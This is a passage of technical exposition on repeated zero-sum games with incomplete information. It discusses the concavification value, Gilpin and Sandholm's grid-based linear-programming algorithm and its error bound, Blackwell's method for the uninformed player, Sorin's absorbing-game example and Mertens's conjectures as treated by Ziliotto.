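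The informed player can guarantee this amount by revealing information once and then hiding the rest. The player runs a lottery that moves the belief to some $p_i$ with probability $\lambda_i$, then plays the average table at $p_i$, ignoring the type. This guarantees $\sum_i\lambda_if(p_i)$ per stage, and the best lottery gives $\operatorname{cav}f(p)$.

In the long run, the informed player can't do better because the belief cannot keep moving by large amounts. Suppose there are two types and payments lie between 0 and 1. Let $p_t$ be the probability of type A at stage $t$. An opponent who knew the informed player's strategy could play optimally for the average table at $p_t$, and would then pay at most $f(p_t)$ plus the expected size of the next change in the belief. The changes are uncorrelated and their expected squares add up to at most $p(1-p)$, so over $n$ stages their expected sizes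 add up to at most $\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. Hence

$$\operatorname{cav}f(p)\;\le\;\frac{V_n(p)}n\;\le\;\operatorname{cav}f(p)+\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}n}.$$

In the two-type example, $f(p)=p(1-p)$ is concave, so the informed player does best in the long run by ignoring its type. When the two types are equally likely, the average is 1/3 for three stages, 9/28 for four and 43/140 for five. Under the bound, the five-stage average could exceed the limit of 1/4 by as much as 0.22, but it exceeds it by only about 0.06.

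In Zamir's three-column game, which Gilpin and Sandholm use as their third example, the informed player should reveal part of its information. For this game

$$f(p)=\min\big(4p,\;4(1-p),\;|4p-2|\big).$$

The function $f$ is 0 at beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1, but 1 at beliefs 1/4 and 3/4, which the partly revealing strategy described earlier produces. Hence $\operatorname{cav}f$ is 1 at belief 1/2. One stage of this game is worth 2, and two stages together are also worth 2, so the average value per stage reaches its limit of 1 after two stages.

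### Computing the long-run value

Finding the best lottery directly is hard because the beliefs $p_i$ and their probabilities are both unknown and $f$ is itself the value of a linear program. Gilpin and Sandholm fix the beliefs in advance as the points of a grid with steps of $1/C$, and their algorithm solves the average table at each point. It then solves one more linear program to find the probabilities $\lambda_i$ that maximise the average of the computed values while keeping the average belief at the prior. The informed player draws a grid point with these probabilities and plays the average table for that belief from then on.

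In Zamir's game, a grid with steps of 1/2 gives the informed player 0, steps of 1/3 give 2/3, and steps of 1/4 give the exact value of 1. Gilpin and Sandholm state that the error is at most $1/C$ when payments are between 0 and 1. Their proof rounds each belief in the best lottery to the nearest grid point, but this can move the average belief away from the prior. We can repair the proof by splitting each belief among the grid points around it, which keeps the average unchanged.

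The proof also assumes that $f$ changes by no more than the largest change in any type's probability. This is true for up to three types but can fail for four. Suppose two types always earn 1 and the other two always earn 0. Raising the probability of each of the first two by 0.01 and lowering that of each of the other two by 0.01 raises $f$ by 0.02, although no type's probability changes by more than 0.01. The error is at most $K/(2C)$ for $K\ge2$ types, so games with many types need a finer grid than the paper's rule gives.

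The uninformed player uses David Blackwell's method. This player chooses a long-run payoff bound for each type, so that the plane defined by the bounds touches $\operatorname{cav}f$ at the prior, and tracks the average payoff each type would have earned from the actions played so far. While every average is within its bound, the uninformed player may play anything. When one exceeds its bound, it solves a linear program for a mixture of actions that pushes the averages back towards satisfying all the bounds. Counting actual payoffs can fail in a short game, as the two-stage example showed, but over a long game the random differences average out.

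Gilpin and Sandholm also explain why approximation is necessary. Aumann and Maschler found a game with rational payoffs in which the informed player's only optimal strategy uses irrational probabilities. A linear program with rational data cannot compute that strategy exactly, just as it cannot compute the irrational value in Raghavan's discounted game.

### When public states also move

The theorem no longer applies when actions change the public state. Sorin's example in *Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* amounts to the two-type game with one extra rule. The first time the informed player chooses U, the payment at that stage repeats at every later stage. Type B never wants to choose U, because it would earn nothing from then on. Type A wants to choose U once, when its opponent plays L.

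Suppose that the game is long, both players know its length, and the types are equally likely. Waiting costs type A time, so the uninformed player must make L more likely as the game goes on. It starts with a probability of about $1/e$, or 0.37, and raises it until L is certain after about 63% of the stages. At every moment before that, choosing U gives type A the same average payoff over the whole game, $1/e$. Type B earns $1-2/e$ on average, so the value per stage approaches

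$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\approx0.316.$$

All payoffs and probabilities in this game are rational, but the limit is not the root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. Backward induction still gives the exact value for any fixed number of stages.

If the uninformed player does not know the length, it can no longer hold the average to 0.316 in every long game. Let $q$ be the highest probability of L that the uninformed player's strategy reaches or approaches. Type A can wait until the probability is close to $q$. In a long enough game, waiting barely lowers its average payoff, so type A earns about $q$ per stage. Type B earns at least $1-q$ by always playing D, so the average over the types is about 1/2 or more. Sorin proves that the informed player has strategies that guarantee almost 0.316 in every sufficiently long game without knowing the length. No single number is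 therefore the value for all long games at once, although each known length has a value.

Jean-François Mertens conjectured that the average value always approaches a limit in a much wider class of zero-sum games, and that a better-informed player can guarantee this limit without knowing the length. In *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information*, Ziliotto (2021) notes that his earlier paper disproved both conjectures in general. He proves them for games with fixed types in which the public state can change at most once, as in Sorin's example. He conjectures that they also hold when the public state can change repeatedly, provided that no hidden component of the state returns to a value it has left. A fixed type meets this condition.
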